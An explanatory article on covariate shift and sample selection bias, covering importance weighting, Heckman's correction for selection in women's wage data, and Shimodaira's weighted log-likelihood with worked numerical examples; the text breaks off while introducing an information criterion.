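# Covariate shift and sample selection bias: how statistics described the gap between training and test data

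## What it means for training and test data to differ

Covariate shift and sample selection bias are ways in which the data used to build a predictive model can differ from the data it is later used on. A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case, the covariates x (also called inputs or features), to predict an unknown fact, the target y. For example, a hospital might want to use a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether they will develop heart disease. Analysts choose the rule by studying the training data, which are past cases for which they know both x and y. They want the rule to predict well on new cases.

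The textbook justification for this procedure depends on the assumption that training cases and new cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution P(x,y), which gives the probability of each combination of x and y. Let ℓ(f(x),y) be the loss, a penalty for predicting f(x) when the truth is y (for instance, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). Kimura and Hino (2024) show in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that, under this assumption, the average loss of any fixed rule over the training cases is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on new cases.

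In practice, training and test data often follow different distributions. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that took several years to develop, during which spam itself changed. They use the term dataset shift for any difference between the training distribution and the test distribution, which describes the cases met in use. Testing the model on a randomly held-out part of the data, the usual safeguard, doesn't reveal such a difference, because both parts come from the same source. Even a separately collected dataset may not reveal it. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them. A larger study that recruits in the same way will have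 the same problem.

### Two ways to split a distribution

Any joint distribution splits into a product of two factors, and there are two ways to do it:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x,y) = P(y) P(x|y)

Here P(x) describes how common each input is, and P(y|x) gives the probability of each target value among cases with input x. In the other factorization, P(y) describes how common each target value is, and P(x|y) gives the distribution of inputs among cases with target value y. Both equations hold for every distribution. They are useful when one factor changes between training and test while the other stays the same, because part of what the analyst learned is then still valid.

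Covariate shift is dataset shift in which P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. In the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting whether a person will have lung cancer in five years (y) from recent smoking habits (x). A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much. A person who still smokes exactly as before has the same risk, so the ban changes P(x) but not P(y|x).

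Suppose 40% of people smoke before the ban and 20% after it, and the five-year risk of lung cancer is 2% for smokers and 0.2% for everyone else. The overall rate of lung cancer then falls from 0.92% to 0.56%, and the share of smokers among the patients falls from 87% to 71%. P(y) and P(x|y) have both changed, but P(y|x), the risk given smoking status, has not. In the lecture notes *Distribution shift*, Wong (2022) describes covariate shift as leaving "the label distribution" unchanged, which is correct only if the phrase means P(y|x).

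Storkey sets aside two complications in a footnote, either of which could mean that the smoking ban changes P(y|x). The first is passive smoking. If a non-smoker's risk depends partly on other people's smoke, the ban lowers that risk. The second is confounding. If the people who quit because of the ban differ in some unrecorded way from those who keep smoking, the remaining smokers may have a different average risk from smokers before the ban. Whether a real change counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes in x.

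Prior probability shift, also called label shift, is dataset shift in which P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of machines that develop fewer faults after a new maintenance policy. Faulty machines look the same as before, but there are fewer of them. In an invented case, an alarm goes off for 80% of faulty machines and 5% of sound ones. If one machine in ten is faulty, an alarm means a fault 64% of the time. If the policy reduces faults to one machine in fifty, the same alarm means a fault only about 25% of the time. An analyst who knows the new fault rate can correct for this with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the old P(y|x) by P_test(y)/P_train(y) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

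Conditional shift is dataset shift in which P(y|x) itself changes. This definition also covers the alarm, but there P(y|x) changes only because the fault rate does. The term is more useful when the relation between inputs and target has changed in a way that can't be calculated from a new rate like that one. Kouw and Loog call this concept shift and define it with P(x) held fixed. Their example is a prognosis model that sorts flu patients into "remission" and "complications". At test time, doctors count further conditions as complications, so the same patients can have different correct labels. Correcting for this requires test cases labeled with their true y, because estimating a conditional distribution takes joint observations of both variables.

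The algebra does not determine which factor will stay fixed. Storkey reasons from causation that, because future cancer does not cause present smoking, it is reasonable to treat P(y|x) as stable. A model of P(y|x) can also predict well when causation runs the other way, as from fault to alarm, until P(y) changes. A model's good performance before a shift is therefore no evidence about which kind of shift will leave its predictions accurate. Storkey's chapter distinguishes six kinds of shift.

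### Selection into the sample

The difference often arises from how cases entered the training data, even though nothing in the world has changed. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, describes this with a selection variable s, which equals 1 if a case enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The test distribution is that of the whole population, P(x,y), and the training distribution is P(x,y|s=1). Zadrozny distinguishes four situations.

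- s depends on nothing. The sample is smaller than the population but otherwise resembles it, and there is no shift.
- s depends on x only, so that P(s=1|x,y) = P(s=1|x). Among people with the same x, those who entered the sample have the same targets, on average, as those who did not. The result is covariate shift.
- s depends on y only. An analyst who keeps every rare case and throws away most of the common ones, to even out the numbers, selects in this way. The result is prior probability shift.
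- s depends on both x and y. Zadrozny sees no hope of learning the relation from the selected sample alone, unless the analyst also has the variables that control selection, recorded for every case including those that stayed out. Econometricians usually work in this situation, and Heckman's model of the 1970s is their best-known answer to it.

The last situation is easy to mistake for the second. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the task is to predict tumour volume from a contrast CT scan. If the researchers discard noisy images, selection depends on the image, x, and the learned relation stays valid. If instead patients who received a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to enter the dataset, the learned relation is wrong, even though nobody selected on tumour volume. The image value in the simulation is the sum of tumour volume, dose and noise, so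 among images with the same value, a higher dose goes with a smaller tumour. Because the sample over-represents high doses, it contains smaller tumours for any given image than the population does, which distorts P(y|x).

Zadrozny's remedy is to include in x every variable that affects selection, even one with no direct bearing on y. In the scan example, this is sound advice if the dose was recorded, because adding it to x makes selection depend only on x again. When the reasons for selection are unknown, or include y itself, the analyst has to assume the second situation. Zadrozny defends this assumption only as more realistic than assuming no selection at all.

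Authors also disagree about what "sample selection bias" means. In most of Zadrozny's paper it means selection that depends on x only. Storkey and Dockès et al. reserve the term for selection that still depends on y once x is known, and call selection on x alone covariate shift. Here it is convenient to use the term more broadly, for any distortion that arises because inclusion in the sample depends on x, on y or on something related to them.

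Bayes' rule shows why selection on x only produces covariate shift. For any kind of selection,

P_train(x,y) = P(x,y|s=1) = P(s=1|x,y) P(x,y) / P(s=1).

If selection depends only on x, the first factor becomes P(s=1|x). Summing both sides over y gives P_train(x) = P(s=1|x) P(x) / P(s=1), so the input distribution changes. Dividing the joint training distribution by P_train(x) cancels the factors that involve s and leaves P_train(y|x) = P(y|x).

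The constant P(s=1) is the overall share of the population that gets into the sample. Storkey's chapter prints the equation without it, so the right-hand side adds up to P(s=1) instead of 1 and is not a probability distribution. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) give the complete form in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*. They add that in practice nobody needs to estimate the constant, because it is the same for every case and multiplying all losses by one number does not change which model has the lowest loss.

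Even when selection on x leaves P(y|x) unchanged, it can make some classifiers less accurate. Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a public collection of personal records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people and then testing on everyone. For logistic regression, which models P(y|x) directly, the gap in error between biased and unbiased samples shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent once y is known, got worse as the amount of biased data grew. Zadrozny concludes that this kind of selection affects logistic regression only by reducing the number of cases. That holds if a logistic curve describes the true relation between x and y. If the model is misspecified, meaning that its family of curves does not contain the true relation, the best fit within that family depends on where the training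 inputs lie, so a change in P(x) matters.

### The importance-weighting identity

The standard correction for covariate shift multiplies the loss on each training case by an importance weight, w(x) = P_test(x)/P_train(x). Inputs that are more common in use than in training count for more, and inputs that are less common count for less. The justification takes two lines (with integrals in place of sums if x is continuous):

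E_test[ℓ(f(x),y)] = Σ ℓ(f(x),y) P_test(x) P(y|x)

= Σ ℓ(f(x),y) [P_test(x)/P_train(x)] P_train(x) P(y|x) = E_train[w(x) ℓ(f(x),y)].

For any model f, the expected test loss equals the expected weighted training loss. In the smoking example, smokers make up 40% of the training data but 20% of the people the model is used on, so a smoker gets weight 0.5 and a non-smoker 1.33. If a model has an average loss of 0.10 on smokers and 0.04 on non-smokers, its unweighted training average is 0.064. Its weighted average is 0.052, which equals its average loss after the ban.

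The derivation needs two conditions. The first is that P(y|x) must be the same in training and test, since both lines use a single P(y|x) for the two distributions. The second is overlap, which means that every input possible at test time must have positive probability in training. Otherwise the ratio has a zero in its denominator. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a dataset of men, which cannot be reweighted into one that includes women. They also describe a million-dollar competition in 2017 to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The people who supplied the scans had to be smokers, so no set of weights would make that dataset informative about people who never smoked. Training inputs that never occur at test time do not break the identity, because they get weight zero.

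The weights depend only on x, so an analyst can estimate them from test inputs whose targets are still unknown. When selection depends only on x, the weights reduce to P(s=1)/P(s=1|x), which gives more weight to cases that were less likely to be included.

The identity holds in expectation, but results from a finite sample can differ. Dockès and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict whether participants smoked. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 with a different age distribution. Reweighting improved a linear model but worsened gradient boosting, a more flexible method. Their explanation is that the flexible model had already captured the relation between the inputs and smoking at all ages, so the weights had no bias to remove and only added variance.

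### Feature reliance

Feature reliance, a separate question from average loss, is the degree to which a model's predictions depend on a given feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give one exact measure. They replace the feature's value in each case with the value from another, independently drawn case, which keeps the feature's overall distribution but breaks its connection with y. Their "model reliance" is the expected loss after this replacement divided by the expected loss before it. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the replacement doubles the expected loss.

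Average loss does not determine how much a model relies on a given covariate. Different models can fit the same data almost equally well while using quite different covariates, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Suppose a machine has two sensors that always agreed during training, and that a rule reading only the first sensor makes the same prediction on every training case as a rule reading only the second. The two rules then have the same loss on each case, so their average losses stay equal even after importance weighting, which multiplies each case's loss by a weight. Yet each rule relies on a sensor that the other ignores.

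Measuring reliance is harder when the features are not columns in a table. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to suppress shape, texture or colour and recorded how much accuracy an image classifier kept. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 28% when they broke up local shape by shuffling small patches, so they concluded that it relied mainly on local shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) disputes this conclusion, arguing that a drop in accuracy also reflects how much category information the alteration removed. After matching blurring and distortion for that loss, it found greater reliance on texture than on shape.

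## Women's wages and the correction for sample selection

Economists in the early 1970s wanted to know how schooling, experience and children affect the wages women can earn. Their surveys recorded wages only for women who had jobs, and many women did not. In the notation above, the covariates x are facts such as years of schooling, the target y is the wage an employer would offer, and the selection variable s equals 1 for a woman who works. A woman with a high offer has more reason to take a job, so s can depend on y even among women with the same x. Zadrozny saw no hope of learning from such a sample without further information about selection. Between 1973 and 1979, the economists Reuben Gronau, H. Gregg Lewis and James Heckman developed a correction that uses data on the women who did not work.

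### Wage offers and observed wages

Gronau (1973), in *Wage Comparisons*, called the problem "selectivity bias" and traced it to how people look for work. In his model, a job seeker receives one offer per period and accepts the first that meets her asking wage. The asking wage is at least as high as the value she places on her time at home, and it rises with that value. Wage surveys therefore include only the offers that people accepted. Gronau expected the bias to be worst in groups with low participation. Over 95% of men aged 25 to 55 were in the labour force, while the rate for women almost never exceeded 55%.

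One of Gronau's examples compares white and non-white married women who receive the same wage offers. If the white women's husbands earn more, these women may value their time at home more highly. They hold out for better offers, so fewer of them may work, but those who do earn more on average. Someone who compared average wages might conclude that employers discriminate against non-white women, even if no employer does. Gronau's corrected estimates implied that observed wages overstated the gap between white and non-white women, but understated the gaps between men and women and between women without and with young children.

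Gronau thought it would be difficult to recover the whole distribution of wage offers from the accepted ones even if asking wages were known, and close to impossible if they were not, so he used a simplified version of his search model. Heckman's approach leaves out the details of job search and uses a second regression equation to describe the decision to work.

### Two equations with correlated errors

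Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, gave the model its standard form, and the journal *Econometrica* published a version in 1979. The model has two equations:

Y1 = X1β1 + U1

Y2 = X2β2 + U2

Y1 is the wage offer to a woman with characteristics X1. The economist wants to estimate the coefficients β1, which show, for instance, how much an extra year of schooling adds to the offer. Y2 is the woman's net gain from working, the offer minus her reservation wage (the lowest wage at which she would take a job). X2 contains the characteristics that affect this gain, such as young children and the husband's income. The errors U1 and U2 stand for causes that the survey does not record, and both average zero over all women. A woman works if Y2 ≥ 0, and the survey records Y1 only for women who work.

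The two errors can be correlated. An unrecorded skill may raise both a woman's wage offer and her gain from working. Let σ12 be the covariance of U1 and U2, and σ22 the variance of U2. Among all women with characteristics X1, the mean offer is X1β1. Among those who work, it is

E(Y1 | X1, X2, Y2 ≥ 0) = X1β1 + E(U1 | U2 ≥ −X2β2).

To calculate the last term, Heckman assumed that U1 and U2 follow a joint normal distribution. Then U1 splits into two parts, (σ12/σ22)U2 and a remainder that is independent of U2 and has mean zero. Selection acts through U2 and does not change the mean of the remainder, so

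E(U1 | U2 ≥ −X2β2) = (σ12/σ22) E(U2 | U2 ≥ −X2β2).

Dividing U2 by its standard deviation √σ22 gives a standard normal variable V, and the woman works if V is at least Z = −X2β2/√σ22. The mean of V above the cut-off Z is φ(Z)/(1−Φ(Z)), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(Z) is the probability of a value below Z. This ratio is λ, the inverse Mills ratio. Multiplying by √σ22 to return to the original units gives Heckman's result:

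E(Y1 | X1, X2, Y2 ≥ 0) = X1β1 + (σ12/√σ22) λ.

The denominator of λ is the probability that a woman with given characteristics works. λ is about 0.2 for a woman with a 90% chance of working, 0.8 at 50%, and 1.8 at 10%. If women in a group are unlikely to work, the few who do must have unusually strong unrecorded reasons, and λ is the average strength of those reasons, in standard deviations of U2. The coefficient σ12/√σ22 converts that strength into wages.

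The formula also shows when selection does no harm. If σ12 is zero, the unrecorded reasons for working are unrelated to wages, so the extra term disappears and an ordinary regression on working women gives unbiased coefficients. If every woman has the same chance of working, λ is the same for everyone and only the intercept is wrong.

### The bias as an omitted variable

A specification error is a mistake in the form of a regression equation, such as leaving out a variable that belongs in it. The survey lacks the wages of women who do not work, and the formula shows that this missing data problem is equivalent to a specification error, because a regression of working women's wages on X1 leaves out λ. The standard result for omitted variables then applies. With one covariate, its coefficient is wrong by the coefficient on λ times the amount by which λ changes when the covariate rises by one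 unit.

An omitted variable is usually one that nobody measured. Here the analyst can estimate it, because the survey records X2 for women who do not work as well as for those who do. Heckman calls such a sample censored. He distinguishes it from a truncated sample, which contains only the selected cases and so gives no way to estimate the chance of selection. The estimator has two steps:

1. Fit a probit model of participation to all the women, workers and non-workers alike. A probit model takes the probability of working to be Φ(X2β2/√σ22), so fitting it gives an estimate of Z, and therefore of λ, for every woman.
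2. Regress the wages of working women on X1 and the estimated λ. The coefficients on X1 estimate β1, and the coefficient on λ estimates σ12/√σ22.

If the assumptions hold, the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, warn that the usual standard errors are wrong, because the errors in the second regression are correlated and their spread varies from one woman to another. The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which estimates both equations at once and makes better use of the data, but was expensive to compute in the 1970s. Heckman reported in 1976 that computing one set of maximum likelihood estimates had cost him $700, against $15 for the simpler estimates.

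### A worked example: mothers' wages

Suppose that mothers of young children and other women receive the same wage offers, 20 an hour on average, but that 30% of the mothers and 80% of the other women work. Suppose also that the coefficient on λ is −2, so women with stronger unrecorded reasons to work tend to have lower offers. This could happen if the survey did not record husbands' incomes and women with high-earning husbands had better offers and less need to work.

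| | Mothers | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wage offer | 20 | 20 |
| Share who work | 30% | 80% |
| Cut-off Z | 0.52 | −0.84 |
| λ | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Mean wage of those who work | 17.68 | 19.30 |

Working mothers appear to earn 1.62 less than other working women, although employers offer both groups the same wages. The omitted-variable result gives the same number, because λ is 0.81 higher for mothers and −2 × 0.81 = −1.62. In a large enough sample, the difference would be statistically significant.

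Heckman wrote in 1976 that variables with no place in the equation for the whole population can look statistically significant in a selected sample. He repeated the point a year later, using children as the example. A regression in which mothers earn less does not necessarily show that employers discriminate against them or that they have lost experience. He added that if an extraneous variable seems to explain wages, this may itself be a sign of selection.

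Selection can therefore make an irrelevant feature look predictive. In this example, motherhood does predict wages among working women, so a model of their wages is more accurate if it includes motherhood. But when applied to women in general, the model predicts 17.68 for mothers whose offers average 20. Testing it on held-out working women would not reveal this error.

Selection can also hide a feature's predictive value. Winship and Mare describe research by Manski and Wise on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which American students take before applying to college. Studies of students within individual colleges had found that scores hardly predicted who would graduate. But those students had already been selected by applying, being admitted and choosing a college, partly for reasons the researchers could not observe. When Manski and Wise modelled these stages together with graduation, the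 test score strongly predicted graduation.

The direction of the bias depends on the sign of σ12. With a coefficient of +2 instead of −2, working mothers in the example would earn 22.32 and other working women 20.70, so mothers would seem to earn 1.62 more. Gronau described bias in this direction when he wrote that observed wages understate the gap between women without and with young children. Heckman's warning about mothers' low wages applies when σ12 has the opposite sign.

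Later work suggests that the sign of the coefficient changed over time. Mulligan and Rubinstein (2004), in *The Closing Gender Gap as a Roy Model Illusion*, argue that in the 1970s American women who did not work could have earned more than those who did, and find that by 1990 women outside work tended to have lower earning power. In *Selection, Investment, and Women's Relative Wages Since 1975*, Mulligan and Rubinstein (2005) applied a Heckman-type correction to surveys from 1975 to 2001 and again found signs of a change from negative to positive selection. On this evidence, a negative coefficient is plausible for the years that Gronau and Heckman studied but would be a poor assumption for later decades.

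### Heckman's estimates

Heckman's 1976 estimates come from the National Longitudinal Survey, which interviewed women aged 30 to 44 in 1967. Of 5,083 women, he kept 2,253 who were white, lived with their husbands and had usable data. Of these, 701, or 31%, worked that year. His participation equation included the number of children under six, the family's assets, the husband's hourly wage, and the woman's own education and work experience. His wage equation included only education and experience, so he assumed that children, assets and husbands' wages have no direct effect on the wages a woman is offered.

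Each additional young child lowered the probit index, the quantity inside Φ, by 0.45. For a woman with a 31% chance of working, that would reduce the chance to about 17%.

The correction changed the wage equation much less. Heckman measured wages in logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.07 means roughly 7% higher pay for each extra unit of the covariate. Adding λ moved the coefficient on education only from 0.068 to 0.069 and the coefficient on experience from about 0.015 to 0.02. The coefficient on λ was about 0.10, with a t-statistic of 1.52, below the value of about 2 that researchers normally require to reject a coefficient of zero. Heckman noted the contrast with Gronau, who had found significant bias. A coding error in the survey's measure of experience had distorted the estimates more. In 1974, using the faulty data, Heckman had estimated a coefficient of 0.048 on experience.

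In the equation for annual hours of work, the coefficient on λ was statistically significant but negative, although the model implied that it should be positive. Heckman called this "disturbing" and developed a more general model in response, which allowed for the fixed costs of having a job. The 1977 paper also allowed for past work experience and current participation to share some unrecorded causes. It again found important selection bias in the equations for labour supply and little in the equation for hourly wages. Women's wages are the best-known example of selection bias, but Heckman found only weak evidence of it in his own data. However, a t-statistic of 1.52 does not rule out bias, since an estimate this imprecise is also compatible with a moderate effect.

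### Objections to the correction

The example of mothers' wages is too simple for the two-step method to correct its selection bias. The analyst observes only two average wages, 17.68 for mothers and 19.30 for other women, but has three unknowns: the average offer to women who are not mothers, the effect of motherhood on offers, and the coefficient on λ. The true values of 20, zero and −2 fit the averages exactly. An average offer of 19.30, a motherhood effect of −1.62 and a coefficient of zero also fit them exactly, but would mean that there is no selection bias and that mothers receive lower offers.

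An analyst can separate selection from differences in wage offers by using a variable that affects whether a woman works but not what employers offer her. Economists call the assumption that the variable has no direct effect on wages an exclusion restriction. Suppose the data now include the husband's income, and that it meets this condition. If 20% of mothers with high-earning husbands work and 40% of mothers with low-earning husbands do, λ is 1.40 for the first group and 0.97 for the second. With a coefficient of −2, the working mothers in these groups earn 17.20 and 18.07 on average. Both groups receive the same offers, so the first group's wages must be 0.87 lower because its λ is 0.43 higher. Dividing −0.87 by 0.43 recovers the coefficient of about −2. The analyst can then remove the effect of selection and find that mothers' offers average 20.

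With many covariates, the method can produce an answer even if X1 and X2 contain the same variables, because λ is a curved function of X2 while X1β1 is linear. But λ curves only slightly, staying within 0.08 of a straight line in Z as the chance of working falls from 80% to 20% and λ rises from 0.35 to 1.40. If X1 and X2 are the same, λ is therefore almost a linear combination of the other variables in the regression. Because of this collinearity, small changes in the data can shift the coefficients a great deal. Winship and Mare conclude that the method usually needs at least one variable in X2 that is not in X1 to work well. Even then, the overlap between the two sets can make the estimates imprecise.

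Analysts have to defend an exclusion restriction by argument, since the data cannot fully test it. Heckman's assumption about children is open to challenge because, as Gronau pointed out, a mother who leaves the labour market may lose skills, which would lower her later wage offers. If recorded years of experience do not capture this loss, children belong in the wage equation, and part of the gap between working mothers and other women reflects a real difference in wage offers.

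Another weakness of the two-step method is that it assumes U2 is normal, both in the probit model and in the formula for λ, and that the mean of U1 changes linearly with U2. Winship and Mare report several tests of what happens when normality fails in a simpler model, in which the value of y alone determines whether it is observed. Goldberger found substantial bias in estimates of a mean even when the true distribution was the logistic, which closely resembles the normal. Arabmazar and Schmidt found little bias when 75% of the sample was complete, but substantial bias in almost every case when less than half was complete. These tests do not apply directly to Heckman's two-equation model, but they are a reason for caution because he had wages for only 31% of the women in his sample.

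Econometricians responded with estimators that do not assume a normal distribution. Many of these keep the two steps but replace the probit model with a more flexible one and estimate the shape of the correction term from the data. Their estimates are less precise. If anything, they also increase the need for a variable that affects only participation, because an analyst who no longer assumes a particular curve for λ can't rely on that curve to separate selection from the effects of X1.

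Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed Monte Carlo studies, in which researchers generate artificial data from known coefficients and check how well an estimator recovers them. A correction is most needed when the two errors are highly correlated and many outcomes are missing, but the two-step estimator is especially imprecise under these conditions. An ordinary regression on the selected cases can then be more reliable, even though it is biased. Puhani advises regressing the estimated λ on the variables in the wage equation before choosing a method. If they predict λ closely, collinearity is a problem and the ordinary regression may be best. Otherwise, he recommends maximum likelihood over the two-step estimator.

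Giles (2012) quotes these conclusions at length in *Assessing Heckman's Two-Step Estimator* and, twelve years after they appeared, knew of nothing in the literature that contradicted them. The quoted passage also includes a defence of Heckman against some of his followers. In 1979 Heckman recommended the method for exploratory work and for providing "good starting values for maximum likelihood estimation", and did not claim that it would work everywhere.

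The closest thing to a test on real data comes from studies of job training. LaLonde compared estimates of how training programmes affected wages with the results of experiments that assigned people to training at random. Winship and Mare describe the findings of his work with Maynard and others as mixed. Heckman's type of correction came closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression. But its estimates often differed substantially from those results, and changed depending on which variables the researchers put in the selection equation. The samples were small and the standard errors large, so the comparison does not settle how well the method works in general.

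The correction remained in wide use despite these problems. In *Sample Selection Models in R*, Toomet and Henningsen (2008) acknowledge more flexible alternatives but still regard Heckman's models as an integral part of applied econometrics. In *The Impact of Selection into the Labor Force on the Gender Wage Gap*, Blau, Kahn and colleagues note that the results of earlier studies varied with the technique, identifying assumptions, data and period. Their own estimates account for selection in several ways and consistently show large falls in the American gender pay gap between 1981 and 2015. Agreement across several sets of assumptions is better evidence than any single application of the correction, because no sample of workers can show which set is true.

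### Why reweighting does not solve the problem

Gronau and Heckman wanted correct coefficients for how schooling or children affect the wages offered to women in general. A model that predicted working women's wages accurately could still get these coefficients wrong. Importance weighting instead corrects the average loss, and does so only if P(y|x) is the same in training and in use. This condition fails here because women who work differ in unrecorded ways from women with the same recorded characteristics who don't.

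In the mothers' example, using the weights anyway makes the estimate of the mean offer worse. Suppose half of all women are mothers of young children. The true mean offer is 20, while the mean wage among working women is 18.86. Weighting each working woman by the inverse of her group's participation rate restores mothers to half of the sample. But women in the same group have the same x and get the same weight, so the average stays at 17.68 for mothers and 19.30 for other women. The weighted mean is 18.49, further from 20 than the unweighted mean, and the false gap of 1.62 between the groups remains.

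Heckman uses weights in an optional refinement of the second regression, which gives more influence to women who were unlikely to be in the sample. This makes the estimates more precise, because the wages of these women vary less around the regression line once λ is in the equation, but the bias is removed by λ. Winship and Mare recommend methods based on the estimated probability of selection only where selection depends on variables that the analyst has observed. In the wage problem, selection also depends on U2, which no survey records.

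## Shimodaira's weighted likelihood of 2000

Reweighting fails for women's wages because selection into work changes P(y|x). The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied the case where only P(x) changes, and asked how to weight the training cases so that a model predicts well on the test distribution. His paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), gave covariate shift its name. In a comment for the 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalled that he coined the term because the paper needed a title. When Shun-ichi Amari asked at a Tokyo workshop why people called it covariate shift, Shimodaira concluded that the name did not convey its context.

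### The weighted log-likelihood

Shimodaira's models are families of conditional densities p(y|x,θ), with one density for each value of the parameters θ. For a straight line with normal errors, θ contains the intercept and the slope. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the observed targets most probable. This is the same as minimising the sum of the losses ℓ = −log p(y|x,θ) over the training cases. Shimodaira multiplied each loss by a weight that depends on the input, so that the estimate θ̂_w minimises

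Σ w(xᵢ) [−log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ)].

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary maximum likelihood. For a line with normal errors of constant variance, it is weighted least squares.

Shimodaira judged each estimate by its expected loss on the test distribution. With this choice of ℓ, the expected loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's density is from the true one, plus a constant that does not depend on θ.

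As the number of training cases n grows, the average weighted loss approaches its expectation, and θ̂_w approaches the θ that minimises E_train[w(x)ℓ]. If w(x) = P_test(x)/P_train(x), the importance-weighting identity makes this expectation equal to E_test[ℓ], so the estimate approaches the θ with the lowest test loss in the family. If the model is misspecified, other weights generally lead to a different θ with a higher test loss. More data reduces the random error in every estimate but does not remove this difference in test loss, so the density ratio is the best choice of weight once n is large enough.

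Survey statisticians already used weights of this kind. When a survey is more likely to include some people than others, they can divide each person's log-likelihood by that person's probability of inclusion, a method called pseudo-maximum likelihood. Shimodaira identifies his weighting with this method in his abstract. Econometricians had a version for choice-based samples, in which selection depends on y, as when a researcher studies how commuters travel by interviewing people at railway stations and car parks. In *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977), Charles Manski and Steven Lerman weighted each person's log-likelihood by the share of the population that makes the same choice, divided by the share of the sample that does. Their weights depend on y and correct for prior probability shift, while Shimodaira's depend on x. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) note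 in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* that the assumption behind covariate shift also underlies problems in missing data and causal inference.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that y = x² exactly and that x can be 0, 1 or 2. These inputs have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in training, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at test time. An analyst fits the misspecified model y = bx by least squares. The best b is the average of xy divided by the average of x². In the training distribution, this is

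b = (0.4×1 + 0.1×8) / (0.4×1 + 0.1×4) = 1.5.

The importance weights are 0.2 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2. Multiplying the training probabilities by these weights gives the test probabilities, so the weighted fit is

b = (0.4×1 + 0.5×8) / (0.4×1 + 0.5×4) = 1.83.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Prediction at x = 1 (true value 1) | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Prediction at x = 2 (true value 4) | 3.00 | 3.67 |
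| Mean squared error, training distribution | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Mean squared error, test distribution | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Weighting almost halves the test error, although it makes the prediction at x = 1 worse. No line through the origin can fit both x = 1 and x = 2 exactly, and the weights move the line closer to the correct value at x = 2, the more common input at test time.

The cost is that the weighted fit depends heavily on a few cases. Among 100 training cases, about ten have x = 2, and together they carry half of the total weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry about as much information as the weighted sample:

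n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Here the effective sample size is 100²/292, or about 34. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average of equally noisy values, so it is only a rough guide to other estimates. If each y also contains an independent random error with variance σ², and the 100 inputs occur in their expected proportions, the variance of b is σ²/80 without weights and about σ²/55 with them. This 44% increase is much smaller than an effective sample size of 34 would suggest, because the cases at x = 2 already contain the most information about the slope.

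### When the model is correct

If the analyst fits y = bx² instead, both methods give b = 1 and a test error of zero. In the lecture notes *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives a short general proof that weighting is unnecessary when the model is correct, and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira. Suppose that some θ* gives the true density of y at every x. At any single input, the expected loss under θ minus the expected loss under θ* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. θ* therefore minimizes the expected loss at each input, so it also minimizes the average over any distribution of inputs. Positive weights have the same effect as changing how common the inputs are, so they leave the minimum at θ*.

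All such weights therefore lead to the right answer as the sample grows, and they differ only in random error. Shimodaira showed that the ordinary, unweighted estimate is asymptotically optimal in this case. With the same noise as before, the variance of the estimate of b in y = bx² is σ²/200 without weights and about σ²/175 with them. Since there is no bias to remove, the weights only increase the variance, by about 15%.

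If the model is nearly correct and the sample is small, the unweighted estimate may also be better, because the small bias that weighting removes can matter less than the variance it adds. In samples of moderate size, the best choice lies between the unweighted estimate and the fully weighted one.

### Weights raised to a power

In a chapter of the 2009 volume, Kanamori and Shimodaira describe a way of moving gradually between the two estimates, by raising the density ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1:

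w(x) = [P_test(x)/P_train(x)]^λ.

At λ = 0 every case has weight 1, and at λ = 1 the weights are the full ratio. Values in between pull extreme weights towards 1. In the x² example, λ = 0.5 changes the weights from 0.2, 1 and 5 to 0.45, 1 and 2.24. The slope is then 1.69 and the test error 0.38. The analyst gets about four-fifths of the improvement from full weighting, with an effective sample size of 72 instead of 34.

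Choosing λ requires an estimate of the test loss, but the analyst has no targets from the test distribution. Shimodaira's solution was an information criterion, a formula that estimates a model's loss on new cases from the same data used to fit it:

IC_w = −2 Σ [P_test(xᵢ)/P_train(xᵢ)] log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ̂_w) + 2 tr(K H⁻¹).

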